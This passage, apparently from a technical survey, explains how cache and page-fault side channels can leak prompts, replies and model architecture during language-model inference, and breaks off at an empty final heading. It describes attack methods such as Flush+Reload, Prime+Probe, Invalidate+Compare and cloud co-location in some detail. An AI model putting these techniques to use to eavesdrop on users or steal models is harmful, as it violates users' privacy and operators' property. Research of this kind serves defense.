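# Cache side channels against large language model inference: attack surfaces and mitigations

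## How language models use memory, and why that can reveal text

A side channel is a physical or timing effect of a computation that reveals information its normal outputs do not. Large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, have several. A model reads memory many times to answer a question, and some of the addresses it reads depend on the words in the question or answer. Someone who shares the hardware can sometimes identify those addresses, mostly by timing their own memory reads, and use them to infer the text. Many of these attacks get their information from caches, the small, fast memories where a processor keeps recently used data.

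Researchers have used cache side channels to recover text from models running on laptops, on shared graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most of a model's arithmetic) and inside encrypted virtual machines. Nearly all of these attacks depend on specific features of the deployment, so it helps to know how a model uses memory between receiving a prompt and returning an answer.

### One prompt, step by step

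When a user types "Is asthma hereditary?", a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or word fragments, and replaces each one with an integer ID from a fixed vocabulary. The model receives only these IDs. Many current models use byte-pair encoding, in which the tokenizer starts from single characters and repeatedly joins adjacent pairs. At each step, it looks up the pairs in a table of merges and joins the one that ranks highest, stopping when none of the remaining pairs are in the table. *OTRO* (Lee, Wang et al., 2026) traces this procedure for the word "BPE" with a leading space. The tokenizer joins the space to "B", then "P" to "E", and stops with two tokens.

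Tokenization normally runs on the CPU, the machine's general-purpose processor, and serving software usually tokenizes the whole conversation again at every turn. Chung, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing CPU-Induced Slowdowns in Multi-GPU LLM Inference*, found that tokenizing took up to roughly 80% of the wait for the first word of a reply when conversations were long, requests came in large batches and the GPU had only 256 new tokens to process. Lee and colleagues tried moving tokenization to the GPU, but it ran 631.7 times slower because the merge steps are so irregular. A few months later, *Taking Tokenization off the Host for Agentic LLM Serving* (2026) reported a practical GPU tokenizer, which handled almost eleven 590,000-token prompts a second using at most 6.7% of the GPU's time.

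Next, the software converts each token ID into a vector, a list of numbers. The model has an embedding table with one row per vocabulary entry, and for token ID *t* the software fetches row *t*. *I Know What You Said* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports that most programs for running models on personal computers do this on the CPU by default, even when the GPU does everything else, but *Detokenization Leaks* (Weiss, Konstantinov and colleagues, 2026) treats CPU placement as a condition that only some deployments meet. llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on personal computers, always keeps the embedding table on the CPU.

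The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, usually on the GPU, and each layer has two parts. The first is attention, which lets a token take in information from the tokens before it. In the notation of Pan and Li (2025), in *A Survey of LLM Inference Systems*, slightly simplified, the layer multiplies the current token's vector *x* by a weight matrix to get a query *q*, and multiplies every token's vector by two further matrices to get a key and a value. Stacking the keys into a matrix *K* and the values into *V*, it computes

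*u* = softmax(*qK*ᵀ)*V*

and adds *u* to *x*. Softmax turns the match between the query and each key into weights that sum to one, so *u* is a weighted average of the values. For "hereditary", a good part of that weight might fall on "asthma".

The second part is a feed-forward network, which works on each token separately:

FFN(*x*) = max(0, *xW*₁ + *b*₁)*W*₂ + *b*₂

The intermediate numbers are the network's "neurons", and the max function sets the negative ones to zero. (Many models use a smoother function in its place.)

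After the last layer, one more matrix multiplication scores every vocabulary entry, and the software picks the next token from the most likely candidates. Data-center software picks the token on the GPU, where this step can take more than 10% of the time per token, according to earlier measurements cited in *FlashSampling* (2026). In llama.cpp's server, picking tokens on the GPU is still experimental and off by default, according to Debian's *llama-server* manual page. Finally, a detokenizer, again on the CPU, looks up the chosen ID in another table and turns it back into text, typically at once so that the user can watch the reply appear.

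### Prefill, decode and the KV cache

The model first processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel, a phase called *prefill*. It then generates the reply one token at a time, a phase called *decode*, in which it looks up each new token in the embedding table and feeds the result back in to produce the next.

A language model looks up the tokens of both the prompt and its reply in the same embedding table, so one leak can expose both. It looks up the reply's tokens in order, spaced out in time, but the prompt's tokens in a jumbled order. Gao and colleagues exploit both properties to eavesdrop.

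Every decode step needs the keys and values of all the tokens so far. Recomputing them each time would be wasteful, so the software stores them in the key-value (KV) cache. Despite the name, this is no processor cache, just a large block of data that the serving software manages, usually in GPU memory. Li, Wang and Chen (2026), in *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy*, give its size in bytes as

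2 × *L* × *H* × *D* × *S* × *b*

for *L* layers, *H* key-value heads (parallel copies of the attention step), *D* numbers per head, *S* tokens and *b* bytes per number. The 2 is there because keys and values take separate space. A model shaped like Llama 3.1 70B, with 80 layers, 8 heads, 128 numbers per head and 2 bytes per number, needs 320 KiB for each token. A 128K-token prompt therefore fills about 40 GiB, half the memory of a large GPU.

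To avoid wasting memory, serving software divides the KV cache into small blocks and lets requests that begin with the same tokens use the same blocks for those tokens. Some services have allowed this sharing across different users, which creates a separate leak.

Even when all of a model's arithmetic runs on a GPU, the CPU stays involved. *Blink* (Siavashi, Scazzariello and colleagues, 2026) points out that in every mainstream serving program, control returns to the CPU after each decode step so the scheduler can choose the requests for the next one. An attacker who can observe only the CPU therefore still gets regular information about the model's activity.

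### Processor caches and shared pages

When a processor needs data, it checks its caches first. If the data is there (a hit), the read is quick. If not (a miss), the processor has to fetch it from main memory, which takes roughly ten times as long. That difference is large enough for any program to measure by timing its own reads.

A cache loads data in fixed units called lines, typically 64 bytes each. A line's address determines which *set*, or group of slots, it can occupy, and when that set is full, a new line replaces an old one. Most CPUs have three levels of cache. Each core has its own L1 and L2, which two programs share if they run on that core at the same time. All the cores share the last level.

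A test by Siavashi and colleagues shows how much one program can disturb another through these shared parts. They ran vLLM, a widely used serving program, on the same server as a file compressor, and neither program had access to the other's data. At the heavier of two load levels, the share of last-level cache lookups that missed rose from 7.0% to 71.6%, and the model's output fell from 7,475 tokens a second to 1,961.

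Operating systems hand out memory in pages, commonly 4 KiB on a CPU, and give each program its own map from virtual addresses to physical ones. When two programs load the same library or file, the operating system often points both maps at a single physical copy. Neither program can change a read-only page for the other, but they share the copy's cache lines, so if the first program has just read a line, the second can read it quickly.

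Programs that use the same shared library share the physical memory pages that hold its code by default. They can share model files in the same way. llama.cpp's server maps the model file into memory by default, so a second program with permission to read the file can share the physical pages that hold the embedding table. GPUs have their own caches and virtual memory, including a translation lookaside buffer (TLB), a small cache of recent translations from virtual to physical addresses. Programs on the same GPU can also compete for space in its caches and TLB.

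### When addresses depend on the text

The embedding step shows the central principle most clearly because there are two ways to do it. One is a literal matrix multiplication, which represents token *t* as a list of zeros with a single 1 in position *t* and multiplies the embedding table by that list. This reads every row of the table in the same order, whatever the token is. The other way is to fetch only row *t*. Both give identical results, but the address read in the second method identifies the token.

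Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model from Meta, has an embedding table with 128,256 rows, one per vocabulary entry, and 2,048 numbers in each row. At two bytes per number, multiplying by the full table would read about 525 MB per token, while looking up one row reads only 4 KiB, which is why implementations use the lookup. Each row spans 64 cache lines, so a line almost always belongs to just one token's row, and an attacker who learns that the model read that line can identify the token.

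The same contrast appears throughout the rest of the model. A dense matrix multiplication, which uses every weight, accesses the same addresses in the same order for any two inputs of equal length, while table lookups and computations that skip work depending on the data can access different ones. Input length is generally still visible. *Privado* (2018) describes a system for running neural networks inside protected memory that was built around this distinction, and notes that the great majority of a network's computation has an access pattern that doesn't depend on the input's contents.

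| Step | Usual processor | Do the addresses depend on the text? |
|---|---|---|
| Tokenizer | CPU | Yes, through the merge and vocabulary tables |
| Embedding lookup | CPU in much local software, otherwise GPU | Yes, one row per token |
| Dense attention | GPU | Only on its length |
| Dense feed-forward network | GPU | Only on its length |
| Scores for the next token | GPU | No |
| Detokenizer | CPU | Yes, one entry per token |

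The table applies to dense models, but many efficiency methods make models less dense. Sparse attention reads the keys and values of only the tokens that seem relevant. *SparLeak* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2026) examined one setup that read only the top 10%. Mixture-of-experts models replace the feed-forward network with many smaller ones and send each token to a few of them. Other software skips neurons whose output is zero. This can save a lot of work, because in the models that *SparSEEty* (Jo, Park and colleagues, 2026) profiled, a neuron was active on average for between 1.48% and 25.65% of tokens, depending on the model. Each of these methods makes memory reads depend on the input in parts of the model that are safe when it is dense.

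Cryptographers encountered this problem first. Software can run AES, the standard cipher for most of the world's encrypted data, faster by using precomputed tables, commonly four of 1 KB each. In the first round, the program XORs a message byte with a secret key byte to get the position it reads in a table, so anyone who knows the message byte and the position can recover the key byte. Each table has 256 four-byte entries, and 16 of them fit in a 64-byte cache line, so learning which line the program read reveals four of the key byte's eight bits. Repeating this for all sixteen key bytes reveals half of a 128-bit key, and later rounds reveal the rest.

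*Cache-timing attacks on AES* (Bernstein, 2004) showed that table lookups in the AES cipher are vulnerable to timing attacks, contrary to what NIST, the US standards agency, had concluded when it chose the cipher in 2000. The paper also argued that it is hard to write software in which the time a lookup takes does not depend on the position it reads. *Efficient Cache Attacks on AES, and Countermeasures* (Tromer, Osvik and Shamir, 2009) then described attacks in which one program uses the state of the cache to detect another's table accesses. Against an encrypted Linux disk partition, 65 milliseconds of measurement were enough to recover the full key.

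The analogy with stealing an encryption key is imperfect. A key stays the same over thousands of encryptions, so an attacker can average out the noise, but each word of a private reply may be generated only once. The attacker can instead use the predictability of language. If a trace is missing one word in ten, a reader or another language model can often guess it, and Gao and colleagues trained models to fill in such gaps.

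### Four positions for an attacker

An attacker's methods and targets depend on their position. The closest position without special rights is an unprivileged program on the same machine, such as a free app or an editor plugin. The operating system stops it from reading the model's memory, but it can time its own reads of pages that both programs share (Flush+Reload) or fill parts of the cache and see what gets pushed out (Prime+Probe). The spy program of Gao and colleagues must be able to open the model file, but it never sends the model a request. The one that Weiss and colleagues describe doesn't need the file, but it must run on the same processor core as the model software, and it sends prompts beforehand to learn what each token's trace looks like. Both attacks aim to recover private text. The model itself is seldom worth stealing in this setting, since most people who run one at home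 downloaded it for free.

*Another tenant on the same server or GPU* is a different customer of the same cloud or computing cluster. Tenants don't normally share files, so a spying tenant has to exploit competition for caches, the TLB and other hardware. Chen and colleagues assume a spy with ordinary rights to run programs on a GPU that the operator hasn't partitioned between users. It is unclear how often language models share hardware with other tenants. Siavashi and colleagues describe shared servers as the norm in production clusters, but also say that an LLM usually gets a whole machine. A spying tenant may want prompts and replies, or the model itself if it is proprietary. Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi (2025), in *Securing Deep Learning Hardware*, survey attacks on models, including one that recovered the layer sizes of a neural network from delays as a shared GPU switched between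 users.

A *hostile host* is the machine's owner, or an intruder who has taken over its system software. A host can ordinarily read everything on the machine, so it has no use for side channels unless a trusted execution environment (TEE) protects the program. A TEE is hardware that encrypts a program's memory and isolates it from the machine's owner and other software. A confidential virtual machine (CVM) gives a whole virtual machine this protection. Intel's version is TDX, and recent NVIDIA data-center GPUs have a similar feature.

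The host still manages the machine's memory and disks. It can make the CVM's accesses to chosen pages fail and record each failure (the page-fault channel). It can also see when the CVM requests more memory and which parts of the disk the CVM reads. Jo and colleagues assume an attacker who has these powers and a copy of the public base model but cannot physically access the machine or query the service. Lee and colleagues also allow physical access. Both attackers target the customer's text, which the TEE is meant to protect.

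*A remote user of the same service* has by far the least access, since they can't run code on the machine and can only send requests and time the replies. They can't see memory addresses, but they can notice when a reply starts sooner than expected because the service has reused KV data from another user's prompt. In Chen and colleagues' comparison of earlier work, the attacks based on time to first token reveal whether the cache had a match and, in one case, how much of the prompt matched. To recover another user's words, the attacker has to guess them first and use the timing to check the guess. However, this is the only one of the four positions open to anyone with an account.

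Power use and electromagnetic emissions also leak text. Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues showed this in *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) with a probe held against a Raspberry Pi. The sizes of the encrypted network packets that carry a reply leak text too, and *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025) classes them separately from cache timing. These channels are different from cache attacks and need different defenses.

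## Ways to observe another program's memory use

What a spy program can learn about a model's memory use depends mostly on whether the two share pages of memory, a processor core, the last-level cache, or only a GPU that switches between them. The host of a confidential virtual machine manages the machine's memory, which gives it a different and much more reliable method.

### Flush+Reload

Flush+Reload needs the most sharing, because both programs must map the same physical page, for example from a shared library or a model file. The spy program removes one 64-byte line of that page from all the processor's caches, waits, and then times its own read of the line. A quick read means that the other program loaded the line during the wait.

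Rauscher, Fiedler and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Novel and Existing Cache Side Channels*, compared Flush+Reload with six other methods, three of them new, on two recent generations of Intel server processor. On the older generation, Sapphire Rapids, a slow cache hit (95th percentile) was still 170 cycles faster than a fast miss (5th percentile). That margin makes Flush+Reload a good choice on a noisy machine. One round took 614 cycles, about a fifth of a microsecond at 3 GHz.

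Each measurement also disturbs the cache, which creates a blind spot in which the spy program misses reads. A spy that didn't pause between rounds missed 89.9% of the other program's reads. Pausing between rounds brings the blind spot close to zero, but several reads during one pause then look like a single read. The Flush+Flush variant times the line's removal from the cache instead of a reload. It had no measurable blind spot and took only 192 cycles, but its margin was half as wide.

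A spy program also has to choose how many cache lines to monitor. Checking one line in every row of Llama 3.2 1B's embedding table in sequence, at 614 cycles per check, would take about 26 milliseconds. By then, a model generating 40 tokens a second would have moved on to the next token.

The main source of error is the prefetcher, circuitry that loads data the processor is likely to need soon. When the model reads one line, the prefetcher may load its neighbors too, so the spy finds lines in the cache that the model never used. The spy's own reads can have the same effect. Rauscher and colleagues warn that this makes it hard to watch several places within the same 4 KiB of memory. Prefetching should matter less for an embedding table with 4 KiB rows, where the spy needs to watch only one line per row, than for a table that packs many short entries into each 4 KiB page.

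### Prime+Probe and cache occupancy

Prime+Probe works without shared memory. The spy fills a cache set with its own data, lets the model run, and then times reads of that data. A slow read means another program has loaded a line into that set. The spy learns only which set was used, and many unrelated lines map to each set.

L1 Prime+Probe requires the spy to run on the same core as the model at the same time. Many processors allow this through simultaneous multithreading (SMT), which lets one core run two programs at once. An L1 data cache typically has 64 sets, and consecutive lines go into consecutive sets. A 4 KiB embedding row is 64 lines long, so reading any such row touches every set once. The spy could therefore detect a lookup but would have great difficulty identifying the token. A detokenizer entry is a better target because it is much shorter, and reading it touches only a few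 sets.

In the tests on Sapphire Rapids, L1 Prime+Probe missed 23.9% of reads when run without pauses, far fewer than Flush+Reload. But when Rauscher and colleagues used each method to pass data between two cooperating programs, 10.9% of the bits sent by Prime+Probe were wrong, compared with 4.9% for Flush+Reload. On the newer Emerald Rapids processor, Prime+Probe's error rate was 1.2%.

Prime+Probe on the last-level cache can work from a different core, but newer Intel processors make it harder. On many older ones, the last level held a copy of everything in the cores' private caches. When the spy pushed a line out of the last level, the processor also removed it from the private caches, so the model's next read of that line had to go through the shared cache, where the spy could detect it. Sapphire Rapids and Emerald Rapids don't keep those copies, so a model can go on reading a line from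 its core's own cache without affecting the last level. Rauscher and colleagues couldn't get last-level Prime+Probe to work reliably on either processor. They built a substitute that measures competition for the last level in another way, but it missed about 90% of reads and carried data at a tenth of Flush+Reload's speed. Intel did not consider their findings a vulnerability.

A cruder method measures *cache occupancy*, the amount of the cache that other programs are using. The spy reads through a large block of its own data and records how much of it other programs have pushed out of the cache. This can't identify which address the target used, or even which cache set, so it suits broad questions, such as when a model is busy or which of several known programs is running. Any other active program adds to the measurement.

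Cache occupancy matters mainly because it can still leak information under some defenses against Prime+Probe. MIRAGE, a proposed cache design, places lines at random so that a spy can't target a chosen set, but programs still compete for the total space. Researchers disagree about whether that competition can expose something as detailed as an encryption key. A 2025 paper reported that it could leak AES keys from MIRAGE, but *Yet Another Mirage of Breaking MIRAGE* (2025) challenges the result. It also describes a claimed break from 2023 that turned out to come from a bug in the researchers' model of the cache.

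### Page faults and the TLB

The hostile host can use the page-fault channel. Jo and colleagues trace the method to an attack by Xu and colleagues on Intel SGX, an older kind of TEE that protects a single program. The host blocks access to a page, and when the program next touches that page, the processor stops the program and reports a fault. The host records the page, restores access and lets the program continue.

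On Intel TDX, the host must call a trusted software module to block the page. It must also make every core that runs the virtual machine discard its old address translations, because a core that still has one in its TLB would read the page without causing a fault. After the host restores access, the core stores the translation again, so the host detects only the first read after each block.

This channel needs no timing, and other programs can't add noise to it because a page either faults or doesn't. However, every fault interrupts the model, so watching many pages slows it down. The host also learns only which page the model accessed, and a page is normally 4 KiB. In Llama 3.2 1B, one embedding row takes up 4 KiB at two bytes per number, so the page nearly identifies the token. Compressing the table to four bits per number, a common way to save memory, fits about four rows in a page.

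*Intel TDX Demystified* (Cheng, Ozga and colleagues, 2023) describes TDX's threat model, in which an attacker can manage the virtual machine's memory pages and processor time and interrupt it at any point. The threat model excludes side-channel attacks such as timing and power analysis. An attacker with physical access may also be able to probe the memory bus, and on some systems even encrypted memory contents leak information.

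An ordinary program can get page-level information by competing for the TLB. As in Prime+Probe, the spy fills part of the TLB with translations for its own pages and later checks which pages have become slower to access. On a CPU, the spy must normally share a core with the model, since each core has its own TLB. TDX blocks one form of this attack by clearing or isolating TLB entries when the processor switches between the protected machine and other software. GPU programs can share TLBs more widely, but GPU pages are often 2 MiB, enough for 512 of those embedding rows. Large pages also make the attack harder on a GPU divided between virtual machines, because a spy with a small share of the memory may not have enough pages to fill the TLB.

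### Caches on a shared GPU

GPU caches are hard to spy on for two reasons. First, a GPU changes its clock speed as its workload changes, which makes cache hits and misses hard to tell apart by timing. In *Invalidate+Compare*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2024) found that on NVIDIA's RTX 3080, a hit at full speed took about 530 cycles, roughly as many as a miss at around a quarter of that speed. Second, programs on a GPU normally take turns. Nearly every turn they measured lasted more than a millisecond, long enough for a typical program to touch almost every cache set, so knowing that the victim used a particular set reveals very little.

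Invalidate+Compare uses the difference between a cached value and the copy in memory, so it doesn't need to time the cache. The spy writes new values to the cache while memory still holds the old ones. During the victim's turn, the victim's data may push some of the new values out of the cache, and the GPU then saves them to memory. On its next turn, the spy discards whatever is left in the cache without saving it and reads the values back. Lines that the victim pushed out return the new value, and the rest return the old one. The spy does this with seven lines in each cache set, which gives a score from 0 to 7 for how heavily the victim used that set.

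The spy needs only ordinary user rights and can watch hundreds of sets at once. Zhang and colleagues used the method to identify websites and keys pressed on an on-screen keyboard, not to attack a language model. It would roughly show a model's activity during each turn, but not the order of individual reads. Switching between programs also disturbs the cache, even when the other program does almost nothing.

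A web page can also attack a GPU's cache, so an open browser tab could be the "program on the same machine" that some attacks require. *Generic and Automated Drive-by GPU Cache Attacks from the Browser* (2024) describes a Prime+Probe attack that runs in the browser without installing any software. On NVIDIA GPUs, the attack detected keystroke timing with F1 scores of 82% to 98% (F1 combines missed detections and false alarms).

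| Channel | Privilege and sharing needed | Resolution | Main source of noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flush+Reload | Ordinary program, shared page, same CPU | One 64-byte line | Prefetching |
| Prime+Probe on L1 | Ordinary program, same core | One L1 cache set | Other reads on that core |
| Prime+Probe on the last level | Ordinary program, same CPU | One last-level cache set | Other programs' reads |
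| Cache occupancy | Ordinary program, same CPU | Amount of cache in use | Any other active program |
| Page faults | Control of the host | One page, usually 4 KiB | Very little, but repeat reads go unseen |
| TLB contention | Ordinary program, same core or GPU | A group of pages | Other programs' page use |
| Invalidate+Compare | Ordinary program, same GPU | Use of one cache set, per turn | Switching between programs |

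### Getting onto the victim's machine

An app on someone's laptop already shares hardware with the other programs running there. In a public cloud, an attacker first has to get a program running on the same physical server as the victim, and the provider decides where each customer's programs run.

Zhao, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Everywhere All at Once*, tested whether an attacker's program could share a server with a victim's on Google Cloud Run, which runs small programs for customers and starts more copies when demand rises. They found that a sudden rise in demand made Cloud Run spread a program's copies over many servers. When they created this demand for their own program, it shared a server with at least one copy of the victim's program every time, in all three of the US data centers they tested. It shared servers with all of the victim's copies in one data center, nearly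 all in the second, and 61% to 90% in the third, depending on the victim's account. In the largest data center, they found at least 1,702 servers and ran copies on 904 of them at once, for about $23. Google classed the finding as an abuse risk and passed it to its Trust & Safety team.

Microsoft's equivalent service, Azure Functions, has a similar weakness. In *Bit of a Close Talker*, Shao, Nazari and colleagues (2025) placed programs from different accounts on the same server using only ordinary customer access. A customer can avoid sharing a server with other customers by renting a dedicated one, but the cheapest cost $323 a month from Amazon and $444 from Microsoft, more than ten times the price of running the same work on a shared service.

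Even when customers share a server, clouds generally don't let them share memory pages, which rules out Flush+Reload between them. Clouds also generally don't let them use the same core at the same time, which rules out L1 Prime+Probe. That leaves the last-level cache, and a design document for Amazon's EC2 service had described attacks on it as impractical. Zhao, Fletcher and colleagues (2024) tested that claim, again on Cloud Run, in *Last-Level Cache Side-Channel Attacks Are Feasible in the Modern Public Cloud*.

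Before a Prime+Probe attack, the spy program has to find groups of its own addresses that fill each cache set. The best existing method succeeded 98.8% of the time on a quiet laboratory machine but only 56.0% on Cloud Run, and working between 3 and 5 in the morning barely helped. Covering all 57,344 sets of a typical server would have taken at least 14.6 hours, while Cloud Run stops a program after an hour at most. New methods cut the time for all sets to 2.4 minutes. The researchers then attacked a victim program that used a vulnerable version of ECDSA, a method for signing data. They recovered a median of 81% of the bits of its secret random numbers, in an average of 19 seconds after landing on the same server. A later overview, *From Colocation to Exfiltration* (Zhao, Morrison and colleagues, 2025), describes the combined work as the first demonstration of information leaking between customers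 on the public service.

This is good evidence that shared cloud servers can leak secrets, but it may not apply to every newer server. Most of the Cloud Run machines had Intel's Skylake or Cascade Lake server processors, which also don't copy everything into the last-level cache. The attack therefore targeted a shared directory that tracks the lines in each core's private cache. Pushing an entry out of this directory also pushes the line out of the core's cache. Zhao and colleagues expect their techniques to work on any Intel server with this type of cache, but Rauscher and colleagues had difficulties on two later generations, which suggests that adapting the techniques might take considerable work.

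The cloud studies also targeted small CPU programs, which providers pack densely onto servers. A large model often has a machine to itself, so its operator is less exposed to attacks from other customers' programs. A small model or a separate tokenizer on a shared service would be more like the programs attacked in those studies.

### Noise, and only one chance per token

On Cloud Run, unrelated activity touched each last-level cache set an average of 11.5 times per millisecond, against 0.29 times on the quiet laboratory machine. If these accesses arrive at random at a rate λ, the chance that a set stays undisturbed for a time *t* is

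*P* = e^(−λ*t*)

At the cloud rate, a cache set has about an 89% chance of staying undisturbed for 10 microseconds but only about a 0.001% chance of staying undisturbed for a millisecond. The formula is a reasonable simplification. It gives a 21% chance for a window of 134.8 microseconds, and Zhao and colleagues put the figure at 18.4% based on their measurements.

A spy therefore gains a lot from knowing exactly when to measure. A model generating 40 tokens a second leaves 25 milliseconds between tokens. At the cloud rate, each cache set would receive about 290 unrelated accesses in that time, while the lookup the spy wants to detect may touch the set once. On personal computers, Weiss and colleagues use Flush+Reload on the tokenizer's shared code to detect when the software is turning a token into text, and take their Prime+Probe measurement around that moment.

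Scheduling also causes gaps and errors in the spy's measurements. The operating system can pause the spy or move the model to another core, where an L1 attack can't observe it. On a GPU, a third program can run between the victim's turn and the spy's. *TIMESLICE-SANDWICH* (2026), which studies a GPU attack that exploits this turn-taking, reports an average F1 score of 94.40% for recovering neural networks, which fell to 73.74% with noise.

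An attacker who can repeat a measurement can reduce the noise by averaging the results. If the errors are independent, *n* measurements reduce the noise by a factor of √*n*, so 10,000 encryptions with the same key reduce it by a factor of 100. The browser attack on GPU caches recovered a full AES key in six minutes from a service that encrypted data on the GPU.

Someone spying on a model's reply can't repeat the measurement, because they can't make the user ask again. Even if the user did, most chatbots choose their words partly at random, so the second reply would probably differ. Even a spy who identifies each token correctly 95% of the time, with independent errors, gets a whole 20-token sentence right only 36% of the time.

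The ECDSA attack faced a similar problem because every signature uses a new random number. But it only had to recover one bit at a time, and the victim accessed the target cache set in a regular rhythm that stood out from background activity. A language model, by contrast, chooses among perhaps 128,000 tokens at each step, and the memory it reads for one token may be far from the memory it reads for the next.

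Before the private conversation starts, attackers can still record many examples of each token's trace from their own prompts, as Weiss and colleagues do. Many programs also tokenize the whole conversation again at every turn, so an attacker watching the tokenizer could observe earlier messages several times.

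## Recovering a neural network's architecture and weights

Early research on side channels in deep learning was mostly about stealing models. A company might spend millions of dollars training a network and then run it on a shared server where a rival could also rent space. The rival would have an advantage over someone spying on a private conversation, because the model stays the same between runs and a failed measurement can be repeated.

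Attackers have reason to steal both a network's *architecture* (the number, type and size of its layers and how they connect) and its *weights* (the numbers it learned in training). Most early attacks recovered only the architecture. Knowing it helps an attacker copy the rest of the network by sending the model many inputs and training a copy on its answers. Without it, the attacker would have to train a copy for every architecture that seemed possible.

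### Counting blocks in a matrix multiplication

*Cache Telepathy* (Yan, Fletcher and Torrellas, 2020) attacked two image-recognition networks, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, running on a CPU. Both are convolutional neural networks, which slide small filters over an image. Software usually computes each layer as matrix multiplications, using a library such as OpenBLAS or Intel's MKL.

The library multiplies an *m* × *k* matrix by a *k* × *n* matrix. Large matrices don't fit in the processor's caches, so it cuts them into blocks of a fixed size and works through the blocks in nested loops, calling the same few functions in the same order each time. A spy program that monitors the cache lines holding those functions can count the calls. The count gives each dimension to within a block or two, and timing gives the remainder. OpenBLAS divides what is left over equally between the last two blocks, and a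 smaller block takes less time. If the spy counts *N* blocks of size *P* along the first dimension, then

*m* ≈ (*N* − 2)*P* + 2*P* × (time for the last block ÷ time for a full block)

For example, if blocks are 512 long and the attacker counts four of them, the last taking three-quarters as long as a full block, then *m* ≈ 1,024 + 768 = 1,792. The attacker can find *k* and *n* from the other loops in a similar way.

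The attacker can then infer the layers from the matrix dimensions. A fully connected network, where every neuron takes input from the whole previous layer, uses one matrix multiplication per layer, and the size of the weight matrix gives the number of neurons. In a convolutional layer, one dimension is the number of filters, and the ratio of two others is the square of the filter's width. An unusually long gap between multiplications suggests that the software was adding in the output of an earlier layer, a connection known as a shortcut.

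The method can't measure *m* or *k* exactly when the dimension is no more than two blocks long. In one ResNet-50 layer, the spy could only narrow a dimension of 784 to between 524 and 1,536. But filter widths and similar settings must be whole numbers, which left a single value close to the true one.

Yan and colleagues counted 352 reasonable settings for each convolutional layer. VGG-16 has five distinct convolutional layers, so there are 352⁵, or about 5.4 trillion, possible combinations. Their cache attack reduced these to 16 when the network used OpenBLAS.

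| Network | Candidates before | OpenBLAS, either method | MKL, Flush+Reload | MKL, Prime+Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 5.4 × 10¹² | 16 | 64 | 1,936 |
| ResNet-50 | 6 × 10⁴⁶ | 512 | 6,144 | 5.7 × 10¹⁵ |

The last figure is so high because MKL handles small matrices with a simpler loop, which Prime+Probe couldn't track. At two GPU-days per candidate and $3 per GPU-hour, training all the OpenBLAS candidates would have cost about $2,000 for VGG-16 and $74,000 for ResNet-50.

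These counts cover only each network's distinct layers or modules, not every repetition. The conditions also favored the attacker. The spy program and the network ran under one operating system on a four-core workstation, and the network used a single thread. The attacker had to know which library the network used and study it beforehand. Flush+Reload required the spy program and the network to share the library's memory, which cloud providers generally prevent.

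### Memory traffic and GPU delays

Hua, Zhang and Suh (2018) had already recovered architectures from a CNN accelerator, a chip built to run convolutional neural networks. They assumed a more powerful attacker, who can choose the network's inputs and see the address of every off-chip memory access. Encrypting the data doesn't stop the attack, because the addresses remain visible.

A layer's output is often too big to keep on the chip, so the accelerator writes it to external memory and reads it back as the next layer's input. When the accelerator starts reading a region it has just written, a new layer has begun. The region sizes reveal the size of each layer's input and output, and only some combinations of filter size, stride and padding are consistent with those sizes.

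For AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, this left 24 possible structures. *Revealing CNN Architectures via Side-Channel Analysis in Dataflow-based Inference Accelerators* (2023) cites that number as a weakness of the method, but it may not matter much to an attacker, who could train all the candidates and keep one of the best. When Hua and colleagues trained all 24, their accuracy ranged from 46.5% to 58.8%. For SqueezeNet, a smaller network, nine candidates remained if its repeated modules were all identical, and a few rounds of training were enough to rule out the poor ones.

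The second part of the attack targets the network's weights. Many networks set negative neuron values to zero, and some accelerators save time by not writing those zeros to memory. The amount of data such an accelerator writes then reveals how many values were positive.

In the simplest case, the attacker sends an image that is blank except for one pixel with value *x*. A neuron that gives this pixel a weight *w* and adds a constant *b*, called its bias, outputs

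max(0, *wx* + *b*)

The attacker changes *x* gradually until the number of values written changes. At that point *wx* + *b* = 0, so *w*/*b* = −1/*x*. A neuron with *w* = 0.25 and *b* = −0.5 and one with *w* = 0.5 and *b* = −1 both switch on at *x* = 2, so the attack recovers only the ratio of each weight to the bias.

Researchers also attacked GPUs. Mohammadi and colleagues describe Leaky DNN (2020), the attack mentioned earlier, which infers layer sizes from the delays as a shared GPU switches between users. Later work extended GPU spying to machines with several linked GPUs. *DeepSniffer* (Hu, Liang and colleagues, 2020) instead trains a model to infer a network's architecture from the volume of its memory reads and writes. The attack requires no prior knowledge of the network, but the attacker needs memory measurements, which can be collected by tapping the memory bus, for example.

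### Compiled networks

Cache Telepathy depends on a library that the attacker can study. Compilers such as TVM and Glow remove that library by turning a network into a standalone program, with code generated for each layer. *DeepCache* (Liu, Yuan et al., 2024) found that these programs still leak, but through their loops. The compiler arranges each layer's loops to use the cache efficiently, and the best arrangement depends on the layer's type and size. Each layer therefore leaves a repeating pattern in the cache.

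The attack records these patterns with Prime+Probe. One neural network condenses a piece of the recording into a short list of numbers, and another finds where the pattern repeats. The attack then looks for the closest match in a database of known layers. Liu and colleagues started with 372 layers from 30 image-recognition networks and excluded their two targets, VGG16 and ResNet18, from the training data.

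On a desktop Intel processor, monitoring the last-level cache identified every layer type and setting in VGG16 and ResNet18 when the networks were compiled with Glow. With TVM, it again identified everything in VGG16, but only 95.2% of the layer types and 92.6% of the settings in ResNet18. Monitoring the L1 cache is normally easier, but it did worse in most cases, recovering only 71.9% of the settings in ResNet18 compiled with Glow. This was partly because Glow produced less efficient code. One of its inner loops read enough data to fill the L1 cache twice, so nearly every cache set looked busy.

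The attacker had to share a core or last-level cache with the network, be able to run the network, and know which compiler produced it. They could use any input, even random noise, and didn't need a copy of the compiled program. The accuracy figures probably overstate how well the attack works, because it can only identify layers that are already in its database, and popular image networks share many layer sizes. A network with unusual dimensions would be harder to identify. Rauscher and colleagues found that last-level Prime+Probe is less reliable on recent Intel server processors.

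DeepCache recovered how the compiler had arranged the weights in memory, but not the weights themselves. Knowing the arrangement could help an attacker who later obtained the raw data. DeepCache also narrowed the possible ways to connect the layers from more than ten million to 16 for VGG16 and 80 for ResNet18.

### Weights from page faults

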